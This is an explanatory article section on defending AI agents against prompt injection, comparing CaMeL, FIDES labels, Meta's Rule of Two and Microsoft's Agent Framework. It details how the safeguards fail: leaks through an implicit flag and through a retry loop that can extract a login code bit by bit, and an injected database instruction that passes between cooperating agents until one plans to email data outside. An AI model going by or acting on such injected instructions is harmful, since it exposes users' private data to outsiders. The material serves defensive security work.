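Information-flow control should reduce the number of approval requests, because an action that satisfies the policy can proceed without one. Microsoft presents this as a main benefit. The size of the benefit depends on the labels. If a company labels nearly all of its documents untrusted, nearly every email to an address the agent looked up would need approval, and employees would soon approve requests without reading them.

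### Leaks that the labels miss

A program can reveal private data without sending it. Garby and colleagues describe roughly the following gap in CaMeL's tracking. A program sets a public flag to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a customer's balance is low. It then sends an email if the flag is still "yes". When the balance is high, the line that would change the flag never runs, so CaMeL never marks the flag as private and lets the email through. Anyone who receives the email learns that the balance is high.

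They found a second gap in how CaMeL retries a failed program. The loop that restarts the program is ordinary Python, outside the part that tracks labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt may depend on private data, so each attempt can leak one bit. Twenty attempts could leak a six-digit login code, since $\log_2 10^6 \approx 19.9$.

An outsider would find either gap hard to exploit, because the planner that writes the program doesn't read the outsider's text. The gaps matter more for the claim that the design is secure whatever the program does. Garby and colleagues built a programming language in which every value carries a label, and used software to check their proof that the labels account for such flows. The proof doesn't rule out a program revealing information by failing to finish. An agent written in the language completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies,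 and two of 1,296 attacks on the agent succeeded.

By design, FIDES does not close every leak. It controls the data in each call, but an observer may learn something from the order of the calls, their timing or the size of the network traffic. It should still stop an attack like ZombieAgent, because it treats an address that the model chooses after reading private mail as private. Costa and colleagues rejected a stricter rule because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible call after the agent has read something private, so an assistant could hardly use the web after opening a mailbox.

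### False answers

Untrusted text can still be false after it is labelled. In the supplier's contract example, CaMeL could stop the hidden text from making the agent open web pages, but the second model's output might still include the false claim that cancelling is free. Costa and colleagues describe a similar case in which an email makes the second model return an empty summary. A policy could require every input to be trusted, including the text of a summary, but then the agent couldn't send anyone a summary of outside mail.

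By default, FIDES treats answers to the user as harmless and doesn't check them, though a developer can add a check. A product could use the labels to mark which sentences in an answer depend on an outsider's text. The purchasing manager would learn little from these marks, since she knows who wrote the contract. They would help more when an assistant combines many sources, as Copilot did in EchoLeak.

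### When one protected agent instructs another

Companies often divide work among several agents, and CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent hands a task to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents running GPT-5.2, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicants' database, which contained an injected instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent had the data summarised without showing it to its planner, then put the summary in a message to the notifications agent.

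The notification agent followed its own rules, as the other agents had, and treated that message as its user's request. Its planner therefore read the injected instruction as trusted text and planned an email to the outside address.

The remedy resembles a parameterised query in SQL. One agent sends another its instruction and the data separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The second agent's planner receives the instruction and the names of the data, but not the data itself. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and zero with this change. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents had crossed from data into an instruction. The change lowered performance on the professional tasks by only a further 3.2 percentage points on average. One of the researchers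 works at AI Sequrity Company, a security company.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler rule that needs no interpreter or labels. In any session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate with the outside. If a task needs all three, the agent must have human supervision or another reliable check.

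Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta but widened the third condition. An agent that changes a supplier's bank details meets that condition even if it can't send data to anyone, so the rule covers fraud and sabotage as well as data theft.

The assistant that emails Bob has all three properties if outsiders can edit the notes or his file. Meta's rule would let it send only to trusted recipients, or only after someone has checked the draft. CaMeL could send the notes without asking for approval if Bob's address came from the company's own directory and he had permission to read them, even if they contained an outsider's comments. A strict reading of Meta's rule would still require supervision, because the session contains untrusted text. However, a developer can apply Meta's rule in an afternoon and explain it to a manager, and one wrong label can't undermine it.

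An agent may also change its properties during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the web without access to private data, then loses its outside connection before it opens internal systems. Text from the web stays in its context and can still distort its answers, a harm that Meta leaves outside the rule.

Meta concedes that users may confirm a warning without reading it, and that the rule works poorly for some background tasks because nobody is there to approve anything. Information-flow control is more useful for such tasks, provided a company can label its data and let the agent stop when a policy blocks it.

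### Use outside research

Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* on 20 May 2026 that FIDES was part of Agent Framework, its software for building agents. Developers can add FIDES to an agent as a separate layer that labels content and carries the labels through tool calls. Microsoft's documentation adds a third confidentiality label, "user-identity", to the public and private ones. The release doesn't mean that Microsoft's own assistants use FIDES.

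Microsoft has also built prototypes with its GitHub Copilot command-line tool and with MCP. One of its scenarios is an attack like Invariant's, made through an issue in a public GitHub project. Labels would let the agent keep working across public and private projects, which a limit of one project per session would prevent. The policy would block a public comment containing private material because the public isn't among that material's permitted readers. A developer who wanted to quote a few lines of private code in a public reply would have to approve the exception.
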